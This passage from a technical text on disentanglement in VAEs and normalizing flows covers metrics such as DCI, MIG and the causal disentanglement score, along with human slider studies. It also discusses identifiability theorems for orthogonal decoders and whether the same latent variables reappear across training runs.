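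DCI disentanglement and the mutual information gap can disagree. In Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE, $z_5$ and $z_7$ seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the rotation angle. Both variables matter only for rotation, which raises DCI disentanglement, but they carry similar amounts of information about it, so the mutual information gap is small.

Neither score uses the decoder. In the hat example, the correlation between height and hats narrows the gap for hats, although each latent variable controls exactly one thing.

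### The latent response matrix

Leeb and colleagues bring in the decoder by changing latent variables and checking what comes back. Their tool is the latent response $h(z)$ from the previous section, the result of decoding $z$ and encoding the output. They take a latent vector, replace $z_j$ with a new random value $\tilde z_j$, and compare the responses before and after:

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h_k(z_{j\leftarrow \tilde z_j}) - h_k(z)|^2\,\big]$$

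The entry $M_{jk}$ measures how much a change in $z_j$ shows up in the $k$-th latent variable after re-encoding. The diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is 0 if the decoder ignores $z_j$. It is 1 if the encoder recovers every value of $z_j$ exactly, because the mean squared difference between two independent standard normal values is 2, and the factor ½ reduces this to 1.

A high diagonal entry shows that large changes in $z_j$ affect the output, but small ones may have no effect. The linear VAE of the previous section has $h(z) = 0.8z$, so its entry is 0.8. The VAE for the two numbers −1 and 1 has a higher entry, about 0.91, although nearly all its outputs are one number or the other.

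Off-diagonal entries can reveal variables that together encode one factor. Suppose a VAE stores an angle as a point on a circle, with the cosine in $z_1$ and the sine in $z_2$, and the decoder uses only the direction of $(z_1, z_2)$. If we start from $(0.6, 0.8)$ and set $z_1$ to 0, the decoder draws an angle of 90 degrees and the encoder returns $(0, 1)$. $z_2$ has moved from 0.8 to 1 although we changed only $z_1$. Changing $z_2$ has a similar effect on $z_1$. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating such a pair as a single latent variable.

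For a normalizing flow the matrix is useless, because $h(z) = z$ and so the matrix is the identity whatever the decoder does. The rotated ring would get a perfect matrix even though both of its latent variables mostly change the angle.

### Connecting the responses to known factors

The response matrix relates latent variables to one another. If a dataset has known factors, the conditioned response matrix relates the latent variables to those factors. For a factor $c$, such as object size, one encodes a group of images that differ only in $c$, then replaces $z_j$ only with values that occur in this group. If $z_j$ holds no information about size, its values hardly differ within the group, so replacing $z_j$ barely changes the response. The entry $M^*_{cj}$ is the size of the response.

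(The original value of $z_j$ has to come from the same group. The published formula draws it from the prior, which would give all factors the same entries, so the calculation presumably follows the verbal description instead.)

The causal disentanglement score condenses this matrix into one number:

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M^*_{cj}}$$

The score falls when a latent variable affects more than one factor. Suppose $z_1$ has an entry of 0.9 for size and zero for shape and colour, while $z_2$ has 0.6 for shape, 0.2 for size and 0.1 for colour. The largest entries for each variable add up to 1.5 and all the entries add up to 1.8, a ratio of 0.83. With three factors the ratio can't fall below 1/3, so Leeb and colleagues rescale the range from 1/3 to 1 onto 0 to 1, which gives a score of 0.75.

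Leeb and colleagues compared this approach with DCI on 3D-Shapes, using the β-VAE with 24 latent variables and $\beta = 4$ from the previous section. The two matrices mostly agreed, but DCI linked variable 4 to the object's scale. In the response matrix, changing variable 20 had a large effect on variable 4, but not the other way round. In the conditioned matrix, variable 20 was the main variable controlling scale, and it also affected the object's shape through variable 4, which was only correlated with scale.

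They also computed the scores for models with different values of $\beta$:

| β | CDS, 12 variables | DCI, 12 variables | MIG, 12 variables | CDS, 24 variables | DCI, 24 variables | MIG, 24 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

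DCI here means the disentanglement part of that metric. All three scores rise with $\beta$, with small differences in size. MIG stays low even for the best models, probably in part because some factors depend on two variables. In the model above, for instance, floor colour depended on variables 16 and 22.

DCI is always lower than the causal score. Leeb and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations reduce it, and that this may unfairly penalize larger representations. Variables 4 and 20 are consistent with the first suggestion. But the gap between the scores is smaller with 24 variables than with 12, whereas a penalty on larger representations should widen it.

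The causal score doesn't check whether every factor has a latent variable. On rendered images from MPI3D, a dataset that shows a robot arm holding objects, the score rose from 0.69 at $\beta = 1$ to a perfect 1 at $\beta = 8$, while DCI fell from 0.33 to 0.13. At $\beta = 4$, all the encoded variation lay in two of the 12 latent variables. If the model with $\beta = 8$ had collapsed in a similar way, it could have got a perfect score by controlling only one or two factors.

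### Asking a separate judge

When Leeb and colleagues describe variable 20 as a cause of variable 4, they mean a cause within the loop of decoding and encoding. The two variables are separate inputs to the decoder, so setting one doesn't change the other. When $z_{20}$ grows, the decoder may change the object's shape, or it may draw the same shape at a larger size and the encoder may wrongly register a change of shape. The response matrix can't distinguish these cases because it measures changes in the image only through the encoder.

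One can instead show the decoded outputs to a classifier that was not used to train the model. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) do this for videos and audio in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*. They first match each known factor with a group of latent variables. To test hair colour, they keep its group fixed, replace all other latent variables with values from another sample, and decode the result. The classifier should still recognise the original hair colour, but its accuracy on the original values of the other factors should fall to chance.

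Swap test results don't always agree with DCI. On dSprites videos with moving shapes, the model that scored highest of six in the swap test (0.70) had a DCI disentanglement of 0.10. The model with the highest DCI disentanglement (0.34) scored 0.67 in the swap test.

The swap score is hard to interpret on its own. On another set of dSprites videos, an ordinary VAE had a swap score of 0.60 but a DCI disentanglement of 0.00. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that their formula compresses the range of scores and biases them upward, because it averages a few terms for preserved factors with many terms for changed ones.

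In the reported results, the groups came from predictors trained on encoded data, so the swap test still relies on correlations to decide which variables to swap. The models had up to 512 latent variables, so passing the test shows that a group controls hair colour but doesn't show that any single variable does.

For videos without labels, Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. They compared its answers with human labels for 100 clips of people talking:

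| Attribute | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Sex | 100% |
| Glasses | 99% |
| Facial hair | 95% |
| Background colour | 92% |
| Hair colour | 84% |
| Lighting | 72% |
| Age group | 65% |
| Shirt colour | 63% |

Such a judge is good enough to check whether a latent variable adds glasses, but not whether it leaves the shirt colour unchanged. It also has to choose from a fixed list of answers, so it will pick a hair colour even when the picture is too blurred to show one. On the two datasets where known labels allowed a check, its ranking of the six models almost exactly matched the ranking based on the labels, although its scores were lower.

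### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

A classifier can only detect factors that somebody has listed. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead used a matching task to test whether people understand a model's latent variables. Each participant saw a decoded picture, a target picture and one slider per latent variable, and had to move the sliders until the two pictures matched. The target also came from the decoder, so an exact solution always existed.

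Ross and colleagues first used two datasets with known factors. One was dSprites, and the other was Sinelines, which they made from lines and sine waves:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

Three decoders, each with five latent variables, were compared on each dataset. One came from a plain autoencoder, which learns only to reproduce its input and has no prior, and another came from a VAE. The third was a "ground-truth" decoder whose latent variables were the known factors themselves. For Sinelines this was the formula above, and for dSprites it was a network trained with the factors as inputs.

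As a baseline, other participants did a single-dimension task, in which they saw one example and had to say whether a latent variable was low, medium or high. For help, they got either traversals of that variable from five base points or groups of examples with low, medium and high values.

Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. Each participant worked with all three decoders. The slider task had five pictures per decoder, and a match required 90% agreement. Participants could skip a picture after 30 seconds of active work.

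| Dataset and decoder | DCI | MIG | Pictures rebuilt with sliders | Correct answers, single-dimension task with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 61% |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 76% |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 81% |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 67% |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |

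The slider task put the decoders in the expected order on both datasets. The single-dimension task did not, and on Sinelines the autoencoder did best. With traversals instead of examples, the dSprites results were 56%, 73% and 60%, so the ground-truth decoder did barely better than the autoencoder. After correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests, the differences in completion between the autoencoder and the ground-truth decoder were significant, but none of the differences in the single-dimension task was.

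Three people who thought aloud while trying the tasks helped to explain this. In the single-dimension task, they matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent variable did. Matching was sometimes easy with the autoencoder, because its high and low examples lacked variety, but it was sometimes impossible with the ground-truth decoders. A rotation near 0 degrees looks like one near 360, so the "low" and "high" pictures were almost the same, and accuracy for rotation fell to about the 33% expected from guessing.

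The layout of the traversals also mattered. Participants almost always answered correctly about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures. People can therefore fail to read a printed traversal even when the latent variable controls exactly one simple factor. Ross and colleagues suggest showing changes in position over time, as a slider does.

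DCI scores only roughly predicted the slider results. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but participants rated the dSprites VAE as much harder (6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than the Sinelines VAE (4.1). The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the object diagonally, which confused the person thinking aloud. DCI doesn't distinguish between a mixture that people find natural and one that they don't.

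People can complete the task without understanding the model, by nudging each slider and keeping whatever raises the agreement. Participants did this when they couldn't make sense of a model. Ross and colleagues argue that this strategy doesn't explain their results, since people improved most consistently over successive questions with the decoders they considered understandable. Still, the completion rate measures how well people handle all the sliders together, so it doesn't show which individual variables they understood.

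### Handwritten digits

MNIST has no list of known factors apart from the digit itself. Ross and colleagues compared five kinds of model on it, again with 15 participants for each. The models included the β-TCVAE, which adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latent variables, and a version of it that also received the digit's label during training and had an extra control for choosing the digit. Participants tried to rebuild seven pictures, each to at least 75% agreement.

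| Model | Latent variables | Pictures rebuilt | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 + digit | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 + digit | 71% | 4.4 |

The model with labels did best, but much of its advantage may come from the digit control, which anybody can understand but the model did not discover by itself. Comparing the β-TCVAE with the autoencoder is a fairer test of unsupervised learning. The difference there, 62% against 38%, is about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but far below the strict threshold needed for the study's many tests.

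The figure for the autoencoder with ten latent variables is probably too high, because Ross and colleagues kept only participants who had rebuilt at least one picture. This excluded 58% of the people who tried that model, compared with 12% of those who tried the labelled model with ten variables.

### What people called the latent variables

Ten computer science students also worked on MNIST while thinking aloud, and they could type a name next to each slider. Five of them used models with five latent variables. Each variable received at most one name in the autoencoder, three or four in the β-TCVAE, and four or five in the model with digit labels.

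Agreement was closest for the labelled model. Four students called its extra control "number", "digit" or "class". The names for its second latent variable were "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". These clearly describe the same change, although skewing and rotating a digit are different operations. Thickness was less clear, because names for two variables mentioned it.

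The names students gave the β-TCVAE's variables varied more. One student called the first variable "thickness", another called it "closedness", and two more called it "0-1" and "2-0". Each name may accurately describe what that student saw, because each started from different random pictures, and a variable that closes a loop could turn a 2 into a 0 and do something else to a 1.

When the models had ten latent variables, all five students agreed that one variable of the labelled model controlled thickness and that two variables of the β-TCVAE did nothing. But for another variable of the labelled model, the entries were "x", "moves a thing" and "no", so people could disagree even on whether a variable had an effect.

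This is better evidence than a name chosen by a model's designers, since the students worked independently. But each condition had only five students, and the experimenters judged which names meant the same thing. Nobody tested whether the names predicted how the sliders would change new pictures.

### Selective display and naming after the fact

Most published names for latent variables come from much weaker procedures, in which the designers look through traversals, pick some rows and write a caption under each. Suppose a model has 32 latent variables, none with a stable role, and 5% of all rows happen to show one clean change. Traversing each variable from 20 base points gives 640 rows, of which about 32 look clean, more than enough for a convincing figure. Barami and colleagues warn about such cherry-picking, especially for datasets with many attributes, and recommend using pictures only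 to supplement measurements.

A second problem is that a name chosen after seeing a row always fits that row. The ring's $z_2$, for example, looked like a variable for horizontal position until a traversal from another base point contradicted that name.

Averaging over many base points leaves less room for selecting examples. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) encode every item in the training set, traverse each latent variable from each encoding, and record how much each output feature varies. They then average over all items and several training runs to produce a table of latent variables against features.

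This works best when the features already have names, as in the data on white wines and football matches. For photographs the features are pixels, so someone still has to interpret the pattern. The variance also ignores direction, so a latent variable that raises a wine's acidity from half of the base points and lowers it from the other half would look the same as one that always raises it.

### A fairer protocol

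For images without known factors, one can separate the choice of rows, the naming and the test:

1. **Fix the rules before looking.** Choose the trained model, the range, the step size and a random set of encoded images as base points. Show every latent variable, or select them by a stated rule, such as the ten with the highest manifold entropy and ten drawn at random from the rest.
2. **Add control rows.** Include traversals along random directions that mix many latent variables. If people name these just as easily, the names are no evidence that single latent variables have special roles.
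3. **Label blindly.** Show several people each variable from several base points, in random order and without saying which model or variable it is. Let them answer "nothing changes" or "no single change" as well as give a name.
4. **Test the names on new base points.** Decode a low and a high value of $z_i$ from each new base point and shuffle the two pictures. Give new participants only the name, for example "thicker", and ask which picture it fits better.
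5. **Report every row and every result,** including names that failed.

In step 4, the participants never see example traversals, so they can't solve the task by matching pictures, as people did in Ross and colleagues' single-dimension task. Guessing is right half the time on average and has a 2% chance of getting at least 27 of 40 pairs right. With a pass threshold of 27, about two of every 100 latent variables with meaningless names would therefore pass. A threshold of 32 lowers the chance for each variable to about 1 in 11,000.

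Passing this test shows that $z_i$ changes thickness, but $z_i$ may change other things too. Participants should therefore also judge the same pairs on the properties that other variables are named after, such as width. If they judge the thicker digit to be the wider one in 38 of 40 pairs, "thickness" describes only part of what $z_i$ does.

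## Would another training run give the same latent variables?

A name that passes a blind test describes a latent variable in one trained model. If someone trains the same network again from different random weights, the variable that thickens digits may have a different number, the effect may be spread over several variables, or no variable may produce it. The result depends on how far the data and the training objective determine the latent axes.

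### Rotating a normal prior

The density of a standard normal prior depends only on the length of $z$, since $p(z) \propto e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$. A rotation $U$ leaves every length unchanged, so $Uz$ has the same distribution as $z$. For any decoder $g$, the rotated decoder $\tilde g(z) = g(U^T z)$ therefore generates the same distribution of images as $g$, and the two fit any dataset equally well, however large.

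Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, illustrate this with faces. Suppose an ideal code consists of the direction of the face $a$, the skin brightness $s$ and the hair length $h$. One rotation of this code makes the first variable $0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h$ and the other two similar mixtures. The rotated code holds the same information and allows equally good reconstructions, but traversing its first variable turns the head, lightens the skin and lengthens the hair together. The rotated ring in an earlier section shows the same effect with two variables. With 2,352 latent variables, a rotation has about 2.8 million free angles.

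### Two impossibility results

A prior without this symmetry does not solve the problem. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen studied how to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture. They showed that the solution is far from unique if the mixing function is only required to be smooth and invertible, with as many outputs as sources.

To see why, suppose the data have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For each point, let $z_1$ be the fraction of data points with a smaller $x_1$, and let $z_2$ be the fraction with a smaller $x_2$ among points with the same $x_1$. Both variables are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, whatever the data look like. Starting with $x_2$ instead gives a second pair with the same properties. On the ring, $z_1$ would set the horizontal position, although angle and radius are also independent.

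Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for disentanglement. They assumed at least two independent latent variables with a known density and allowed any decoder. Under these assumptions, the latent variables can be replaced in infinitely many ways by new ones that have the same distribution but each depend on every old variable. One way is to convert each variable to a normally distributed one, rotate, and convert back. A uniform prior therefore does not make the latent variables unique if the decoder is unrestricted.

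Both theorems concern what the data can determine without further assumptions. Training can still give repeatable variables if the network or objective favours some decoders over others. Locatello and colleagues also compared six training objectives. According to Galperin and Köthe's summary, they found that the random seed and penalty strength mattered more than the choice of objective.

### What orthogonal columns rule out

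Independent mechanism analysis, which an earlier section introduced through the speakers at a party, restricts the decoder by requiring orthogonal Jacobian columns. To see how this helps, take two orthogonal columns of lengths $a$ and $b$ and rotate the latent plane by an angle $\varphi$. Apart from its sign, the dot product of the new columns is

$$(a^2 - b^2)\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

It is zero if $\varphi$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the rotation only swaps the variables or flips their signs. Otherwise it is zero only if $a = b$. So if the two columns differ in length, requiring orthogonality rules out every rotation that would mix the variables.

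If the Jacobian's columns have equal lengths, requiring them to be orthogonal doesn't rule out any rotation of the latent variables. In the decoder $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$, both columns have length $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$ everywhere, so they stay orthogonal when the latent variables are rotated. Rotation also leaves a standard normal prior unchanged, so infinitely many versions of this decoder have orthogonal columns and generate the same data distribution.

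Nearly equal lengths are almost as bad. A rotation by 45 degrees creates an overlap of

$$\log\frac{a^2+b^2}{2ab}$$

which is 1.5 nats at the centre of the ring, where one column is almost nine times as long as the other. If one column is only 2% longer, the overlap is 0.0002 nats. A penalty on overlap then has hardly any effect on the rotation.

For a linear decoder with a normal prior, Galperin and Köthe prove that maximum likelihood with the overlap penalty leads to principal component analysis. If all the variances differ, the solution is unique except for order and sign. For nonlinear decoders, they make the weaker claim that orthogonality tends to single out one rotation.

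### Why VAEs lean towards orthogonal columns

The usual VAE objective has no explicit term for orthogonality. Rolínek and colleagues explain why it favours orthogonal columns anyway. The encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the noise is small, the squared error it causes in the decoded image is on average

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\|J_i\|^2$$

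Less noise gives a sharper image, but the KL penalty contains $-\log\sigma_i$, which grows as $\sigma_i$ shrinks. For two variables, keeping the penalty constant roughly means keeping the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ constant. The error is then lowest when both variables contribute equally to it, where it equals $2\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\,\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|$.

Rotating the latent plane changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram between them. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are orthogonal. For example, these are the best noise levels at the centre of the ring if $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0.01$:

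| Latent axes | Column lengths | Best noise levels | Squared error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle and radius | 0.44 and 0.05 | 0.034 and 0.30 | 0.0004 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.0020 |

The rotated VAE has 4.5 times the error for the same penalty. If the encoder could add correlated noise, the rotated VAE could rotate its noise too and avoid the extra error. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the objective would then be the same for every rotation. The preference for one rotation over another therefore comes from the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix. They assume that people chose a diagonal matrix to make the calculation easier, which is why the title says "by accident".

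Their analysis requires that each latent variable either has little noise or goes unused, which they report happens early in VAE training. Reizinger and colleagues (2022) analysed an almost deterministic VAE. As Simon and colleagues summarize the result, the diagonal covariance makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, and because the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal too.

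Simon and colleagues also argue against the older explanation that VAEs separate factors because their prior is independent. Flows with a normal prior are under the same pressure towards independent latent variables, yet ordinary flows don't separate factors. In their other experiment, described in an earlier section, allowing correlated noise in a VAE lowered its scores.

### A theorem for orthogonal decoders

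Simon and colleagues prove that orthogonality can make the latent variables identifiable, so that any two models that fit the data have the same variables up to order and a separate rescaling of each one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the theorem restricts the decoder. It has five general conditions:

1. The decoder is invertible on the set of data it generates, and it is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. It therefore has no kinks.
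2. The latent vectors fill a region without holes.
3. The Jacobian columns are orthogonal everywhere.
4. Two decoders for the same data cannot differ in a purely joint way. At each data point, a rotation $R$ relates the column directions of one decoder to those of the other. If, at some point, all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single latent variables are zero, then all its mixed derivatives must be zero too.
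5. If we express each latent variable as a percentile, the decoder extends smoothly to the ends of the range, and its columns remain linearly independent there. (A rotation that leaves the latent distribution unchanged may come first.)

In addition, one of two conditions on the latent distribution must hold:

- **Independent variables:** the latent variables are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
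- **Dependent variables:** the latent variables may be correlated, but their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur.

The proof compares two decoders that generate the same data. Converting the latent vectors of one into those of the other maps a cube of percentiles onto itself. Condition 5 ensures that this map sends corners to corners and edges to edges. Along an edge, orthogonality allows $R$ only to reorder variables or flip signs, so $R$ is constant there. At each corner, an edge runs in every variable's direction, so all of $R$'s single-variable derivatives are zero there. Condition 4 makes the mixed derivatives zero there too, and because all the functions involved are real-analytic, $R$ must be constant throughout the cube.

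If the latent variables are independent, those from two training runs may still differ by one fixed rotation. This rotation can mix the variables and keep them independent only if at least two of them are Gaussian.

Condition 4 is the hardest to justify. Suppose $R$ turned the directions by an angle of $16\,u_1(1-u_1)\,u_2(1-u_2)$ radians, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are percentiles between 0 and 1. The two decoders would agree along all four edges of the square, but their directions would differ by 57 degrees at the center. Condition 4 rules this out by assumption. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect belonging to several factors together, but to none individually, would contradict the idea of independent mechanisms. They treat orthogonality and condition 4 as part of the definition of a factor, and don't expect anyone to verify them on a dataset. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion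 for real images only if the reader accepts that definition.

### The ball on the field

Simon and colleagues compare two orthogonal descriptions of a ball's position on a field, either two distances along the sides or a distance and direction from the centre. The condition on combinations determines which description the theorem gives. On a rectangular field, it gives the distances along the sides, even if the ball spends most of its time in certain areas and the two distances are correlated.

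On a round field, neither description meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The distances along two perpendicular axes can't both be large, and a decoder that uses direction isn't invertible at the centre, where direction has no effect.

Another of their examples shows that some condition on the latent distribution is necessary. A decoder that returns its input unchanged has orthogonal columns, and its latent variables are the pixels. If the latent variables are allowed to depend on one another in any way, this decoder can fit every dataset.

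### Does a normal prior meet the conditions?

A standard VAE or flow has only Gaussian latent variables, and their ranges are unbounded. Taken literally, neither version of the theorem applies.

Replacing each latent variable with its percentile would not necessarily avoid this problem. The rescaling is harmless, and the new variables are uniform, independent and bounded, but condition 5 becomes hard to meet because a tiny change in percentile near the ends of the range corresponds to a huge change in the normal variable. The decoder meets the condition only if it levels off at the same rate as the tails of the prior become thinner.

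This can happen if the data cover a square evenly, because the decoder can turn each normal variable into its percentile and use the two percentiles as coordinates. Any rotation that mixes the variables would then create overlap, despite the normal prior. But a linear decoder never levels off, and Kingma and Welling's digit decoder levels off too slowly, so its output changes faster and faster per percentile towards the ends. Many other networks fail condition 1 because they use rectified linear units, which have kinks.

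Simon and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data that met its conditions. They trained 720 flows with three, six or nine latent variables, half of them with a penalty on overlap. With six independent variables, the penalty raised the average correlation between true and recovered variables from 0.71 to 0.96. A VAE reached 0.82 and a β-TCVAE 0.89. The flows with the penalty also did well when the true variables were correlated.

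These results show that training can find the solution when the conditions hold. However, some runs got stuck with a folded latent space, so Simon and colleagues added a term that kept the edges of the latent region in place. Using this term requires some knowledge of that region. The main text also describes the prior in the independent tests as Gaussian, while the appendix describes it as logistic, and only the logistic prior meets the theorem's condition on independent variables.

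### Recovering ten angles and ten radii

The ten-ring data test a normal prior directly, because their 20 true latent variables are independent and normal. Galperin and Köthe gave each angle about 15% less spread than the one before, and did the same for the radii, so no two true columns have the same typical length. They also applied a random rotation to the data before training so that a flow wouldn't find the right axes by accident.

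An earlier section compared the entropies of the two flows they trained on these data, one with the overlap penalty and one without. To compare the flows' individual variables with the true decoder's, they calculated the overlap between each learned column and each true column. This overlap becomes infinite if the two columns always point in the same direction. They also calculated the correlations between learned and true latent values.

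Neither table showed any pattern for the plain flow. For the flow with the penalty, both tables were diagonal once the variables were sorted by manifold entropy. Each learned variable matched one true variable, so only this flow had recovered the true angles and radii.

The flow separated each angle from its neighbour better than one might expect from the size of the penalty, since mixing the two by a 45-degree rotation creates an overlap of only about 0.014 nats. The theorem of Simon and colleagues does not cover this case, because all the true variables are Gaussian and the radius has no upper limit. But the data were ideal for the method, as the true columns were exactly orthogonal and clearly different in length, and neither property is guaranteed for photographs.

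### Training with one column at a time

Galperin and Köthe developed the entropy-ordered flow for photographs. Earlier sections used it for its entropy spectra and local changes in faces. It has the same objective as the principal manifold flow of Cunningham and colleagues, but the weight of the overlap penalty is now called $\lambda$. The main difficulty was the number of dimensions, because the small CelebA photographs have $D = 2{,}352$ colour values and the exact penalty requires computing 2,352 Jacobian columns per image.

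Like Cunningham and colleagues, Galperin and Köthe compute only one random column $i$ per image and use $D\log\|J_i\|$ in place of the sum of all the log lengths. The resulting estimate of the overlap is right on average. For example, suppose $D = 3$, the columns' log lengths are 0, −1 and −2, and the log volume is −3.1, so the true overlap is 0.1. The estimate is 3.1, 0.1 or −2.9, depending on the column, and the average of these is 0.1. A training step takes only 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow.

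The example also shows that single estimates are very noisy. The noise comes from differences in column length, which are large in a model that ranks its variables clearly. At $\lambda = 10$, the overlap per variable was 0.002 nats, but a single estimate for a whole batch of 512 images was typically off by 0.030 nats. Galperin and Köthe suspect this noise is why such a heavy penalty made the variables less repeatable than $\lambda = 1$ did.

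### Matching variables between runs

To find out whether two runs learned the same variables, Galperin and Köthe compare the directions in which the variables change an image:

1. Encode the same 256 training images with both models and compute the full Jacobian at each.
2. Replace each Jacobian with the nearest matrix whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1.
3. For every pair of columns, one from each model, square the cosine of the angle between them and average over the images.
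4. Match the variables one to one so that the total is as large as possible. A matched pair counts as stable if its average is at least 0.5.

Squaring the cosine removes the effect of sign flips, and the matching allows for columns in a different order. Step 2 prevents false matches. In a model with a lot of overlap, most columns point roughly in the few directions in which the data vary most, so columns from unrelated models look alike. When Galperin and Köthe randomly rotated the latent spaces of two trained flows, 527 pairs passed the threshold without step 2 and none passed with it.

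The threshold is strict for small features. Shifting a column sideways by one pixel lowers its squared cosine with the original to about 0.30 on average. A variable that makes the same change to the mouth, but slightly further to the left, could therefore count as unstable.

Correlating the latent values that the two encoders assign to the same images is simpler, but it can give a different answer. In both FactorVAE and the nested-dropout flow, the values of about six leading variables had squared correlations of at least 0.95 across runs. The directions of the six best-matched variables agreed less well, with scores from 0.89 to 0.70 for FactorVAE and from 0.87 to 0.54 for the flow.

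Two training runs can give a latent variable the same value on every input and still produce different traversals. Suppose both encoders set $z_1 = x_1$, but one sets $z_2 = x_2$ and the other sets $z_2 = x_2 - x_1$. Raising $z_1$ while holding $z_2$ fixed then moves the output to the right in the first model and diagonally in the second.

### Results on faces

The table shows results for CelebA after 300 epochs, except for AnnealedVAE, which Galperin and Köthe trained for 100. The overlaps cover the 32 variables with the highest manifold entropy so that they are comparable, since a VAE has only 32 variables. The attribute score uses 40 labelled properties, such as whether a person wears glasses. It is higher when one variable predicts a property clearly better than any other.

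| Model | Overlap per variable (nats) | Stable variables per pair of runs | Attribute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.035 | 121 ± 5 | 0.72 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.13 | 25 ± 4 | 1.00 |
| Plain flow | 1.2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Nested-dropout flow | 0.20 | 8.5 ± 1.8 | 0.24 |
| FactorVAE | 0.38 | 15.7 ± 1.2 | 0.72 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.55 | 10.3 ± 1.2 | 0.44 |
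| β-VAE | 0.50 | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 0.46 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.77 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | 0.40 |
| PCA | 0 | 653 ± 9 | 0.52 |

After 500 epochs, the flow with $\lambda = 1$ had 154 ± 10 stable variables. FactorVAE and the nested-dropout flow did not improve with longer training. The VAEs had less overlap than the plain flow, as the diagonal-covariance theory would suggest, but far more than the flows with the penalty.

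The matched variables also had similar importance across runs. Galperin and Köthe ranked the variables of one 500-epoch run by how well they matched those of five others. For the 100 best-matched variables, the ranks by manifold entropy typically differed by only four places between runs. However, only 55 of these variables passed the threshold in all five comparisons. A variable that matches well between two runs may therefore have no good match in another.

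The flow has more stable variables than FactorVAE, but they make up a smaller share of its total. Only 121 of the flow's 2,352 variables are stable, about 5%, so a variable picked at random will probably not be found again in another run. FactorVAE has 32 variables and uses about 20, most of which are stable. Giving the VAEs 64 variables did not help them, so the comparison is not unfair simply because they are smaller.

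Most of the flow's variables carry only noise, and these can never be stable. The noise has equal strength in every direction, so rotating these variables among themselves changes neither the likelihood nor the overlap. PCA has the same limit. With ten noisy copies of each training image, it reproduced 653 components, which is about how many have a larger variance than the noise. With 500 copies, it reproduced 1,252, because more samples reveal smaller differences in variance.

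### Stable, orthogonal and recognizable

The other results contradict two conclusions that the first row of the table might suggest: that low overlap makes variables stable, and that stable variables match factors people recognise.

A penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$ removed most of the plain flow's overlap and barely reduced the likelihood, but only 4.0 ± 1.7 variables were stable. The formula for rotated columns probably explains this. Variables of similar importance can mix almost freely without creating much overlap, so different runs can all have low overlap and still learn very different variables.

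Conversely, variables can be stable for uninteresting reasons. The flow normally contains 12 layers that can learn to mix all dimensions. Galperin and Köthe trained versions with different mixing layers for 100 epochs. With all 12 layers learnable, about 47 variables were stable, compared with 9 when only the last could learn and 3 when none could. When they removed the layers, about 1,830 were stable, but nearly all of these represented single pixels, which are the same in every run because the network starts from the pixel axes. Fewer than ten of the 100 most important variables were stable.

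The table also shows that models with more stable variables do not always capture recognizable factors better. The flow with $\lambda = 0.1$ had the best attribute score but only a fifth as many stable variables as the flow with $\lambda = 1$. PCA had no overlap and by far the most stable variables, but its attribute score was lower than FactorVAE's.

The benchmarks with known factors are less favourable to the heavier penalty. Galperin and Köthe trained smaller, convolutional flows on dSprites and Shapes3D and calculated DCI disentanglement, the score from the previous section that is high if each latent variable matters for only one factor:

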